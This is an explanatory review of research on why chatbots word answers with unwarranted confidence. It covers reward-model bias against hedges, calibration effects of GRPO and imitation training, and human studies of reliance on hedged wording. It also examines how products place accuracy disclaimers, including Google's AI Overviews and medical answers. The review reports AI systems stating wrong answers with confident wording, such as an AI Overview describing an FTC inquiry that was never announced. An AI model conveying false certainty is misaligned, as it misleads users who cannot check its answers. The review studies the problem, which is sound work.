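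The mathematics is sound, but it describes the best strategy for a test-taker, and the paper has no experiment in which a model guessed less after developers changed the scoring. The incentive also doesn't affect every developer equally, given how rarely Gemini 4 Argon answers wrongly when it could abstain. The argument is better at explaining why a model answers than why it sounds sure. A grader that checks only the final answer would presumably give "1986" and "probably 1986" the same mark, so the scoring doesn't explain why a model leaves out "probably".

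### Hedged answers get lower ratings

One possible cause is that people prefer confident answers. In a common form of post-training, people choose the better of two answers, and developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict these choices. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives hedged answers lower scores, the chatbot learns to leave hedges out.

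In an early study, *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave an open reward model questions about capital cities, followed by various openings for an answer. Plain openings scored highest, averaging 4.03, compared with 0.82 for emphatic ones ("I'm certain it's") and −1.86 for hedged ones. The human ratings behind that reward model showed a mild dislike of hedges, which appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. They showed no preference for emphatic wording, which was also slightly more common in the rejected texts.

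The difference between 4.47% and 5.02% is small, and the hedged texts may have been worse answers. To address the second possibility, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) controlled whether the answers were right in *One Bias After Another*. They tested five reward models, four of them near the top of the field and the fifth the one Zhou and colleagues had used. All five preferred wrong answers stated without a hedge to wrong answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the right answer carried this hedge and the wrong one didn't, the reward models' accuracy in picking the right answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

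Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the reward models. They found the direction in a reward model's internal activity that separates hedged from flat answers, and subtracted it. Afterwards the reward models favoured flat wording on questions where they ranked the answers correctly, and hedged wording where they didn't. Their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. The team didn't train a chatbot with the corrected reward models, so the effect on chatbot answers is unknown. An older experiment, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), did train chatbots with a recalibrated reward model, with a modest effect. On one set of questions, the chatbot's most common confidence score fell from 10 out of 10 to 9.

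Reward models often score right answers above wrong ones, so *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) goes too far in concluding that training on human ratings makes models structurally indifferent to truth. A reward model can penalize hedges and still reward accuracy, and the penalty on hedges is enough to explain a uniformly confident tone.

### Imitation and reward

Some post-training doesn't involve human taste. For instance, a program may check a model's answer to a maths problem and give a reward if it is right. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) argues that reward training inherently produces overconfidence, while training a model to imitate text does not.

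Suppose answer A is right in 70% of similar cases and answer B in the other 30%. A model that imitates the data does best by giving A a probability of 0.7. If the model instead gets one point per right answer and chooses A with probability *q*, its average reward is 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*. This is highest when *q* is 1, so the model should always choose A. Anyone who reads *q* as the model's confidence will then see 100% for an answer that is right 70% of the time.

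To test this, Xie and colleagues trained three versions of a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on the same data. The first learned to imitate correct answers. The second used GRPO, a popular method that samples several answers to a question and makes the better ones more likely. The third used DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Calibration error | Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one |
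|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2% | 0.163 | 81% |
| After imitation | 82.0% | 0.034 | 88% |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 81% |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 79% |

Imitation removed about four fifths of the calibration error. But the two reward-driven versions were also slightly better calibrated than the original, which Xie and colleagues attribute to their higher accuracy. The developer had already trained the released model with GRPO, a form of reward training, so the experiment is good evidence that imitation repairs calibration but weaker evidence that reward training damages it. "Confidence" here means the model's internal probability, which is only loosely related to its wording.

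*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) suggests that a detail of GRPO may be to blame. Its models had to predict the probability of chance events. GRPO pushed their predictions to the highest or lowest value available, and the calibration error was 0.24. The error stayed below 0.01 with PPO, another reward method that Xie and colleagues name as a cause of overconfidence. It also stayed below 0.01 when GRPO was run without the step that divides the rewards for each question by their spread.

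A small calculation shows how dividing by the spread could make a model overconfident. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and the model samples two predictions, 70% and 90%, with squared error as the penalty. The 90% prediction's penalty is lower by 0.08 when the event happens and higher by 0.32 when it doesn't, so the 70% prediction has the lower average penalty, as it should. Dividing by the spread of the two penalties makes both gaps the same size. The 90% prediction then does better on average, because it has the lower penalty 70% of the time, and training pushes the model's prediction upwards.

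The two results are compatible because one concerns a probability that a model reports as its answer, and the other concerns the probability the model assigns to its answer. Given both results, the claim that reward optimisation causes overconfidence is too broad, though it may well hold for GRPO.

It is less clear how any of this affects wording. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) points out that GRPO reinforces every word of a successful answer equally, including words that are only a matter of style. If most successful answers are unhedged, unhedged phrasing should become more likely along with the correct content. Reward could affect tone this way, but the study measured probabilities and didn't count hedges.

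### The same answer, from the user or from the model

Overconfidence also depends on whose answer the model is judging. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with one of its four possible answers and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. In one version the answer appeared in the user's message, and in the other it appeared in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it.

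Average confidence was higher for the "own" answer by 16 points when measured by the probability of the word "true", by 18 points when the model gave a percentage, and by 27 points when it chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same effect, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. A tendency to flatter the user would have produced the opposite result.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, including ones it would never have chosen. Since only one option can be right, the four confidences should add up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, and to between 135% and 243% when the options were presented as the user's answers. The researchers think that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. A chatbot is therefore most biased when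 asked "Are you sure?" about its last reply. Pasting the reply into a new message as one's own suggestion should give a better, though still inflated, estimate.

### Doubt as an exception

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, looked inside a model, again Qwen3-4B, for the source of false certainty. They used 450 short stories, such as one in which a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, but not the white one. If asked whether the pencil is in the blue box, the model should say that it might be. In the 300 stories that left the answer open, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it replied in words, in 27% when it could say "I don't know", and in 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

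The last figure needs some caution because any score below 5 counted as doubt, and the model was asked to rate its confidence in "the answer" without giving one first. But the spread from 14% to 80% is another sign that hedges, abstention and confidence scores aren't interchangeable.

The researchers then broke the model's internal activity down into features, which are components that respond to particular kinds of content. Certainty came from a broad set of features that were active in both kinds of story, and no feature specific to certainty mattered much. Doubt depended on a small dedicated group. Suppressing 20 doubt features cut correct expressions of doubt from 99% to 0%, while suppressing the top 20 "certainty" features changed nothing. Amplifying the doubt features by a factor of 2.5 corrected 32 of 34 falsely certain replies. Amplifying them by a factor of three also turned 30 of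 82 wrong commitments into "I don't know", but shifted only 1 of 241 overconfident ratings.

So this model sounds confident by default, unless something triggers its doubt features strongly enough. The study covers one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and it doesn't show whether post-training created this default.

### Why more hedging isn't the answer

If a model's level of doubt can be adjusted directly, a developer could increase it. When Mazzaccara and colleagues did so on a different set of questions, the model expressed more doubt about improbable things, such as eating soup with a bucket. It also wrote that someone "could" start a fire using kindling, where before it had written "can".

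Hedges that are unrelated to accuracy don't help readers spot errors. If a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right and hedges 20 at random, about 16 of the hedged answers will be right and 4 wrong, the same proportion as among the rest. A reader who discards the hedged answers avoids about 4 errors but loses about 16 correct answers. Hedging every answer is no better, because readers then can't use the hedges to tell which answers are less reliable.

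Zhou and colleagues tested how misplaced hedges affect people's decisions in a trivia game, with 25 players per version, where players decided whether to rely on an assistant's answers. When the assistant hedged only its wrong answers, players made the right decision 97% of the time. In another version, it hedged five right answers in the first 20 rounds, and players averaged 66% in the miscalibrated rounds. Their average rose to 98% once the hedges became accurate. A precise statement of uncertainty can still be useless, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of a chatbot that is "1/365 certain" of somebody's birthday.

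### What developers ask for, and what training can do

Leading developers ask their models to express doubt. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and behaviour the company wants from its models, lists calibration as part of honesty and says Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or a lack of knowledge when relevant. In the February 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, "Express uncertainty" is a guideline and ranks below "Do not lie", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's list of its rules in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The October version of the *Model Spec* (2025) says that personalisation in ChatGPT will never override principles above guideline level, which implies that it may override guidelines. OpenAI has since published tests of how well its models follow the document, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*.

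A written request has to compete with whatever the training rewards, so several groups have changed the reward. A method called RLCR makes the model state a confidence *c* with each answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives its reward as

*R* = *z* − (*c* − *z*)²,

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the penalty from the Brier score. A model that is 30% sure earns 0.09 on average if it states 30%, and −0.27 if it states 90%. Guessing still pays under this reward, but only with an accurate label attached.

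In practice, RLCR can learn only from the confidence values that the model produces during training. If the model nearly always states 95%, training has few chances to reinforce an answer of 40%, even when 40% would have received a higher reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that RLCR pushed stated confidence towards the extremes. The paper's method, DCPO, trains accuracy and confidence separately and produced a more even spread of confidence values.

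Xie and colleagues reported the clearest numbers, for an imitation step they added after reward training. They also tested it on deciding when to look something up. The original Qwen3-4B looked up between 25% and 31% of trivia questions at confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, because its confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1. Over the same range, the model trained with the added step looked up between 2% and 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, it looked up 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from looking up all of them.

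A program can act on such a number directly, but it helps a reader only if the chatbot puts it into the answer.

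## How readers respond to a confident or hedged answer

People tend to take confidence as a sign of knowledge, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. This is often reliable among people who know each other. A colleague who says "I'm certain the deadline is Friday" will look foolish if it was Thursday, so she has a reason to say "certain" only about things she has checked. Ulmer and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a strong claim persuades more but attracts more scrutiny if it proves wrong, while a hedge protects the speaker's credibility.

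The heuristic also benefits people whose confidence is unjustified. In three experiments for *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, the psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone had college students compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely each of several stocks was to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident, so where the first said 70% the second might say 95%. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and in the last two that adviser's confidence also affected how knowledgeable they thought the adviser was. In Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), Stone adds that people think the more confident adviser has been right more often, even when that isn't so. Overconfidence can therefore distort people's impression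 of the track record they could use to detect it.

People may trust a confident speaker less once they learn of an error. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and three co-authors had people judge two witnesses to a car accident. According to The Psychologist, people at first found the confident witness more credible, but favored the unconfident one after learning that both had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day. In two further experiments, by MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, people chose between witnesses who contradicted each other. They assumed that confidence was a valid cue until they had evidence of how well a witness's confidence matched the facts, then relied on that evidence instead.

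People can hold a confident speaker to account only if they find out about the speaker's errors. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found in *Cheap talk and credibility* that people rely on the confidence heuristic when feedback about an adviser is unavailable or costly.

People using a chatbot usually get no feedback on whether its answers are right. Someone who asks when Bob Marley's home became a museum doesn't know the answer, and if the chatbot wrongly says 1987, nothing that happens later is likely to reveal the error. To check, they would have to do the search they used the chatbot to avoid. Ulmer and colleagues note that people usually guard against misinformation by judging the source and the plausibility of what it says, which also works less well with a chatbot.

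Even a reader who does catch an error can only trust the chatbot less in general, right answers included, if its tone never changes.

### What readers infer from the wording

Readers respond strongly to hedges. In their trivia experiments, Zhou and colleagues recorded how often people relied on an answer after each of dozens of opening phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Between these extremes, similar phrases had widely different rates, with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". All the rates are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 decisions per phrase, so differences of about ten points may be chance. But a developer who replaced "pretty sure" with "pretty confident" might change people's behaviour far more than intended.

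In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) examined whether readers trust a model's answers the right amount by comparing readers' confidence with the models' internal confidence. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Readers saw only the text, without any confidence figures.

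For each model, the table gives the calibration error and the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. Guessing would make that chance 50%.

| Model | Model's internal confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, wording matched to internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10 points / 75% | 26 points / 59% | 15 points / 69% |
| PaLM 2 | 15 points / 75% | 29 points / 60% | 23 points / 65% |
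| GPT-4o mini | 14 points / 78% | 17 points / 59% | 11 points / 69% |

Readers given ordinary explanations could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities separated the two fairly well, but the wording of the explanations didn't reflect those probabilities.

The calibration figures probably make readers look more overconfident than they would be in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from across the range of the models' internal confidence, so an unusual number were hard. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those in the experiment. A reader who expected the model's normal accuracy would have seemed overconfident. This is less of a problem for the comparison of how well readers and models told correct answers from incorrect ones, because both faced the same questions.

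In a second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the explanations sounded and how long they were. Readers were least confident in answers that came with "I am not sure", more confident with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident with "I am sure". Longer explanations also made readers more confident. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, the short ones 24 to 34, and the shortest, which gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, about nine. Yet readers told right answers from wrong ones no better with the long explanations (54%) than with the nine-word ones (57%), so they seem to have taken length itself as evidence that an answer was right.

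Length and hedging can have opposite effects on a reader. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. When told to sound unsure about its correct answer, velocity, GPT-3.5 wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. It then argued for its answer anyway. A reader would have to weigh the hedge and the false reason for doubt against a long defence of the answer.

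The last column of the table shows a simulation in which the wording followed the model's internal confidence. No reader used a chatbot that chose its wording this way. Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording a reader saw happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, that meant "not sure" up to 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75% and "sure" above that. They chose cut-offs that gave good results on the same data, which makes the method look better than it is. But when they averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, readers of GPT-3.5 still reached 65%, with a calibration error of 20 points, both better than with ordinary explanations.

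Matched wording helped readers judge which answers to doubt, but it didn't help them answer the exam questions themselves. Across the multiple-choice experiments, readers gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

### Strong wording in several languages

Hedges sound more certain in some languages than in others, and their effect on what readers do may vary too. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured how often strongly worded answers were wrong and how often people relied on such wording.

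In the first half of the study, GPT-4o and two Llama models answered 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages. The prompts included examples with phrases expressing a level of confidence, because models rarely use such phrases unless asked. Human raters, or classifiers trained on their ratings, sorted the phrases into weak, moderate and strong. Averaged over the languages, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the larger Llama model and 49% for the smaller one. GPT-4o's error rate for these answers was lowest in English (11%) and highest in Mandarin (18%).

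Part of the difference between languages comes from knowledge rather than tone. GPT-4o answered 81% of the questions correctly in English and 76% to 78% in the other languages. Its strong wording was also a somewhat useful sign of accuracy, since about 19% of its English answers were wrong overall but only 11% of the strongly worded ones were. Strong wording from the Llama models was hardly a sign of accuracy.

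The second half tested readers who were fluent in English and one other language, with 45 people each for French, German and Japanese. They saw 30 hard geography questions in each of their two languages, with only the start of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded GPT-4o answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
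| How often people relied on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| The two multiplied | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

Rathi and colleagues call the last row the overreliance risk. It estimates how often a strongly worded answer would be both wrong and believed. It doesn't account for how often a model uses strong wording, and it combines exam questions for the models with geography questions for the readers, so it is better for comparing languages than for predicting errors.

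GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in the other languages, with weak markers in 59% of its answers. Yet the same bilingual people relied more on an answer in Japanese than on one in English, whether the marker was weak, moderate or strong. Hedging is so common in Japanese that readers seem to treat much of it as ordinary politeness. A developer who translated English hedges word for word would therefore give Japanese readers a weaker warning.

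Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on plain answers, which have no marker of confidence, even more than on emphatic ones. Chatbots normally give plain answers.

### Less reliance or better judgement

Since less reliance isn't always better, the test of a hedge is whether reliance falls more on wrong answers than on right ones.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer, and let them use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The other groups saw answers from a fictional search engine. These answers were adapted from real Microsoft Copilot answers and were right on four of the eight questions. For one of these groups, half of the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that". For another, half began with impersonal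 doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong.

Since the questions had only two possible answers, the published accuracy figures also give the rates of agreement with the AI:

| Group | Agreed with right AI answers | Agreed with wrong AI answers | Difference | Own accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
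| AI without hedges | 89% | 67% | 22 points | 64% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 89% | 60% | 29 points | 68% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90% | 52% | 38 points | 73% |
| No AI (matched its answers by coincidence) | 78% | 35% | 43 points | 74% |

Kim and colleagues' results for first-person hedges look impressive. People who saw these hedges agreed with far fewer wrong answers and no fewer right ones. The split between right and wrong answers is exploratory, but the analysis of overall accuracy was planned in advance, and it found a statistically significant rise from 64% to 73%.

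The hedges were placed at random, so they couldn't show which answers were wrong. They probably improved people's judgement by sending some of them to a better source, where they could find some of the errors. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Eleven participants wrote that uncertain answers made them use the links provided, and thirteen wrote that such answers made them search for themselves.

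The benefit also depended on how bad the AI was. Within the group that saw impersonal hedges, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by about 12 points when the AI was right (from 95% to 83%) and raised it by about 15 points when the AI was wrong (from 33% to 48%). With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, that is a small net gain. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and the effects had stayed the same, the average effect of a random hedge would have been

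0.9 × (−11.7) + 0.1 × 15.2 = −9.0 points.

The same calculation for first-person hedges gives a loss of about 2 points. These figures are rough because they rest on small differences and on how people behaved with an unusually unreliable AI. But they illustrate why a hedge that helps when a system is wrong half the time could do harm when it is wrong a tenth of the time, unless the hedge appears mostly in wrong answers.

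The advantage of "I'm not sure" over "It's not clear" is less certain than the table suggests. Compared with no hedges, only first-person hedges had a significant effect on accuracy and agreement. But when Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of hedge directly, they found a significant difference only in people's willingness to use the system. Willingness averaged 2.9 out of 5 with first-person hedges, 3.4 with impersonal ones and 3.3 with none. A company that adopted first-person hedges might therefore lose users.

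Participants' explanations of the hedges suggest why first-person and impersonal hedges might work differently. About 21% of the first-person group attributed the uncertainty to the AI's own limits, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often attributed it to conflicting information or a hard question. A few participants across the two groups thought the hedge was meant to avoid liability or make the AI seem thoughtful, and neither explanation gives readers much reason to check an answer.

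Together with Steyvers and colleagues' results, the experiment suggests that hedges work best when they mark the answers most likely to be wrong and readers can look those answers up. Hedges that follow the model's internal confidence help readers judge which answers to doubt, but don't improve readers' own answers if they can't look anything up. Randomly placed hedges can improve people's answers by prompting a useful search, but they also make people doubt some right answers. Players in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game did almost perfectly when only the wrong answers were hedged, but no current chatbot hedges that accurately.

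### Who checks, and when

How people respond to a hedge also depends on the habits they already have. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. Each page showed an answer from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, which was right for half of the questions, and a button that opened a Google search. A browser extension recorded the pages people visited, which is better evidence than asking them what they did. In the medical experiment, people said they had used the linked sources for about two thirds of the answers, but they clicked on a link for only about one third.

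Most of the 199 participants consulted websites other than AI tools either for all six questions (82 people) or for none (63). Whether the chatbot's answer was right had no detectable effect on whether they consulted these sites. People who trusted chatbots more visited fewer outside sites, and people visited more when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot. Yazan and colleagues treat trust as an attitude people had before the task, but they measured it afterward, so catching the chatbot in an error could have lowered it.

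The share of people who never checked may well be higher in ordinary life, because participants earned a small bonus for each question and had a search button on the page. The researchers also excluded people who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes. That makes sense for data quality, but some of those people may have been behaving as they do at home.

Checking other sources didn't reliably help, either. Across all the answers, visits to ordinary websites had no measurable effect on accuracy, while visits to other AI tools were associated with slightly higher accuracy. The researchers chose questions on which web sources conflict, so the result applies more to hard cases than to searching in general. In the medical experiment, by contrast, the people who had no AI and nearly always searched for themselves did best.

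Yazan and colleagues also tested a warm tone. Half of the participants used a neutral chatbot, and the other half used a warm one that gave the same information but began with "Amazing question!" and added emojis and emotional words. Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer, and the paper concludes that warmth amplifies over-reliance. But the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large and only just missed statistical significance, so warmth may make people agree more whether or not the chatbot is right. Warmth had no detectable effect on how often people opened other sources, so it seems to have affected whether they went along with an answer more than whether they checked it.

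All of these people knew they were taking part in a study. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) looked instead at 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real English-language conversations, most of them with ChatGPT or other well-known chatbots. In about three quarters of the exchanges, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model sorted these replies into accepting the answer, asking for support ("What is your source?") and challenging it ("The notice says Monday"). Users asked for support or challenged the answer 29% of the time.

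Hedging was very weakly related to how users responded. After an answer with uncertain wording, the odds that a user would ask for support rather than carry on were 10% higher than after other answers, and the odds of a challenge were 4% higher. In conversations about technical problems, users asked for support more often after uncertain wording but challenged the answer less often. Overall, the wording of an answer and the presence of links predicted the user's next move only slightly better than chance.

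The figures can't show that uncertain wording caused users to question answers, because nobody assigned the hedges in these conversations. An answer about a difficult subject may be both more hedged and more likely to be questioned. Biswas and Lin adjusted for topic, length and model, among other things, but not for how hard each question was. They also found that scrutiny was concentrated in certain conversations. Among those with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned 71% or more of the answers. This fits the fixed habits in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, though users can also question many answers in a conversation because the chatbot keeps getting things wrong.

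Users may heed hedges despite the weak link, because chat logs contain only what people type. Asking a chatbot for its source isn't the same as comparing its answer with another one, and the logs don't record clicks on links or visits to other sites. The study counts users as accepting an answer if they carry on without a visible objection, so a user who reads "probably 1987", doubts it and finds the right date on another site counts as accepting if the next message moves on to something else. If the user never comes back to the conversation, the exchange isn't in the data.

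## Where products place their warnings, and why there

Chatbots rarely hedge unless a prompt asks them to, so most of the warnings about uncertainty that users see are in text the company wrote in advance. A company can put that text in several places, and it can also train the model to write its own warnings. The table lists the positions in roughly the order a new user sees them.

| Position | When a user sees it | Distance from the claim | Can it vary with the answer? |
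|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of use or usage policy | Before the first question, if the user opens the document | A separate page | No |
| Sign-up screen | Once, before the first question | Days or months before most answers | No |
| Line near the input box | Whenever the chat is open | Same screen, outside the answer | In principle, but the wording is normally fixed |
| Text above or below an answer | With each answer | Anything from one line to several screens | Yes, for example by topic |
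| Text behind a click | Only after the click | One click, and often the end of a longer text | Yes, for example by topic |
| Sentence the model writes | While reading the answer | Inside the answer, sometimes next to the claim | Yes |

Warnings in the first position in the table can be detailed, but few people read them. When a journalist asked about medical questions, Anthropic pointed to its usage policy, which classes diagnosis and patient care as high-risk uses and requires a qualified professional to review any AI-assisted content or decision. Someone at home asking Claude about a rash has no such professional available. Anthropic also uses the last position in the table. In the same statement, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it said that it trains Claude to acknowledge its limits as an AI when people ask medical questions.

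A sign-up screen at least reaches every user once. Google shows users under 18 some media literacy material when they start, according to *Google Search* (2026), a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media for children. Google also reminds teenagers more often that AI answers can contain mistakes.

The familiar warning in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini is a line near the input box. It stays in place as the conversation scrolls, so it is always visible but never beside any particular claim. A warning below an answer scrolls with the text, and its distance from a claim depends on the answer's length. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026), answers to patients' questions averaged 215 words from Claude Sonnet 4 and 785 from Grok 3. At 240 words a minute, a reader would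 reach a notice at the bottom of an average Claude answer in a little under a minute, and one at the bottom of an average Grok answer in more than three. By then, the reader may already have relied on a wrong dose in the opening sentence.

A voice product can't put a warning at the bottom of a spoken answer the way a chatbot can on a screen. It can give the warning once at the start, repeat it with every answer, or leave it in the app and the terms of use. Repetition is more tedious in speech because listeners can't skip it. "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses" takes about three seconds to say, or a minute over twenty answers, while "probably" takes a fraction of a second and qualifies a specific claim. Spoken warnings may also have an advantage, since Reis and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional.

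Personal agents carry out tasks as well as answer questions, so their warnings can come too late. If an agent reads that an airline refunds part of a fare after the trip and books the flight on that basis, a warning below its report reaches the user after the money is spent. A useful warning would have to come before the booking, probably as a request to confirm the refund policy. A request to confirm only the booking wouldn't draw the user's attention to the doubt about the refund.

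### The moving notice in Google's AI Overviews

Someone who searches Google hasn't signed up for a chatbot and may not have wanted one, so Google can only place its warnings around the answer. It has tried several positions there.

In April 2025, Google was testing the words "Check important info" in AI Overviews, with a more prominent link to further information, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Tests Check Important Info Disclaimer* (2025). Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* (2025) described a November test of a much larger notice at the bottom of the answer, which read "Double-check important information" and added that it is a good idea to look in several places. Android Authority, following up a bug that had made AI Overviews get the current year wrong, noticed that "AI responses may include mistakes" had moved from behind a "Show more"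 button to the visible part of the answer. These are all outside observations, and Google shows different versions to different people, so they establish only what some users saw.

The placement of warnings became a pressing issue in health searches. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that some AI Overviews gave misleading health information. According to Search Engine Journal, Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that, as far as it could tell, the answers linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice. Google then removed the summaries for two searches about the normal range of liver tests, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare*.

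A second Guardian report, published in February and carried by the Irish Examiner as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, was about the warnings themselves. The health summaries had no disclaimer when users first saw them. Users who clicked "Show more" got additional medical text, with the notice below all of it in smaller, lighter type. The notice described the text as informational, advised consulting a professional for medical advice or a diagnosis, and closed with the only sentence about accuracy: "AI responses may include mistakes." If one reader in four clicked and half of those read to the end, one in eight would have reached that sentence.

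Google did not deny this. A spokesperson said it was inaccurate to suggest that AI Overviews don't encourage people to seek professional advice, since besides "a clear disclaimer" they frequently mention medical attention within the summary, "when appropriate". The reply is fair, but it addresses only part of the Guardian's criticism. Advice to see a doctor has the advantage that it can appear near the claim and vary with the question. But it concerns what to do next, and a reader can follow it while still believing a wrong normal range for a liver test. Google had also said that AI Overviews would inform people when it was important to verify the information, but nothing on the first screen did so.

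The critics in the Irish Examiner article mostly wanted the notice moved. Tom Bishop, head of patient information at the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan, asked for it to be the first thing on the page, in the same size type as the rest. Sonali Sharma, a researcher at Stanford University, best explained why it matters that readers have to click to see the disclaimer. She said that a single summary at the top of the page feels complete, and this reassurance discourages readers from scrolling and clicking further. Sharma also pointed out that the summaries can be partly right and partly wrong. A bigger notice at the top would not help readers tell which parts are wrong, because it would apply to the whole summary.

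Google's most candid wording is also the furthest from the answers. *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, an undated help page, states that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes", which is stronger than "may". It advises people to check important information in more than one place and to ask several versions of the same question. The second suggestion is better than anything in the short notices, because conflicting answers are a sign of doubt that readers can find without the company's help. The page also states that users can't turn AI Overviews off, but can filter the results after a search to show only web links.

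In its July assessment, Common Sense Media found that Google generally included the notice "AI can make mistakes" but still did not always show it. The assessment drew on more than 2,600 tests of AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's more conversational search feature, using accounts set up as belonging to children aged 11 and 15. In one answer without the notice, an AI Overview was asked what the US Federal Trade Commission had announced that week about Meta and described an inquiry that the commission had not announced. A reader used to seeing the notice could take its absence as a sign that the answer was reliable, and in this case would have been misled, though nothing suggests that Google withholds the notice from wrong answers.

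### Medical disclaimers inside the answer

The last row of the table is the only position where a warning can easily vary with the content of an answer. Researchers have counted such warnings most carefully in medicine, and in the best-known count they almost disappeared.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) collected 500 questions that patients commonly type into search engines, with 100 in each of five categories: symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication, mental health, and test results. They put each question to about 17 language models three times between February and April 2025. They did the same with 1,500 medical images, asking, for instance, "What does my mammogram mean?" The share of answers to the written questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for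 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models.

Under this narrow definition, an answer counted only if it explicitly stated that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. "I suggest you consult your physician" did not count because it doesn't mention the model's own limits.

Two features of the study's design make the fall look smoother than it was. The years are when companies released the models, and all the testing took place in 2025, so the figures compare model generations more than they record what users saw each year. The starting figure also comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which put a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers on mental health and 0.3% of those on medication and drug interactions. The 2024 average depends largely on one model too. Gemini 1.5 Flash included disclaimers 57.2% of the time, and if the nine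 models of that year count equally, it accounts for 6.4 of the 7.5 percentage points.

The low figure for 2025 is more reliable because models from four companies all had low rates. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them in 1.8% of answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them in 2.1%.

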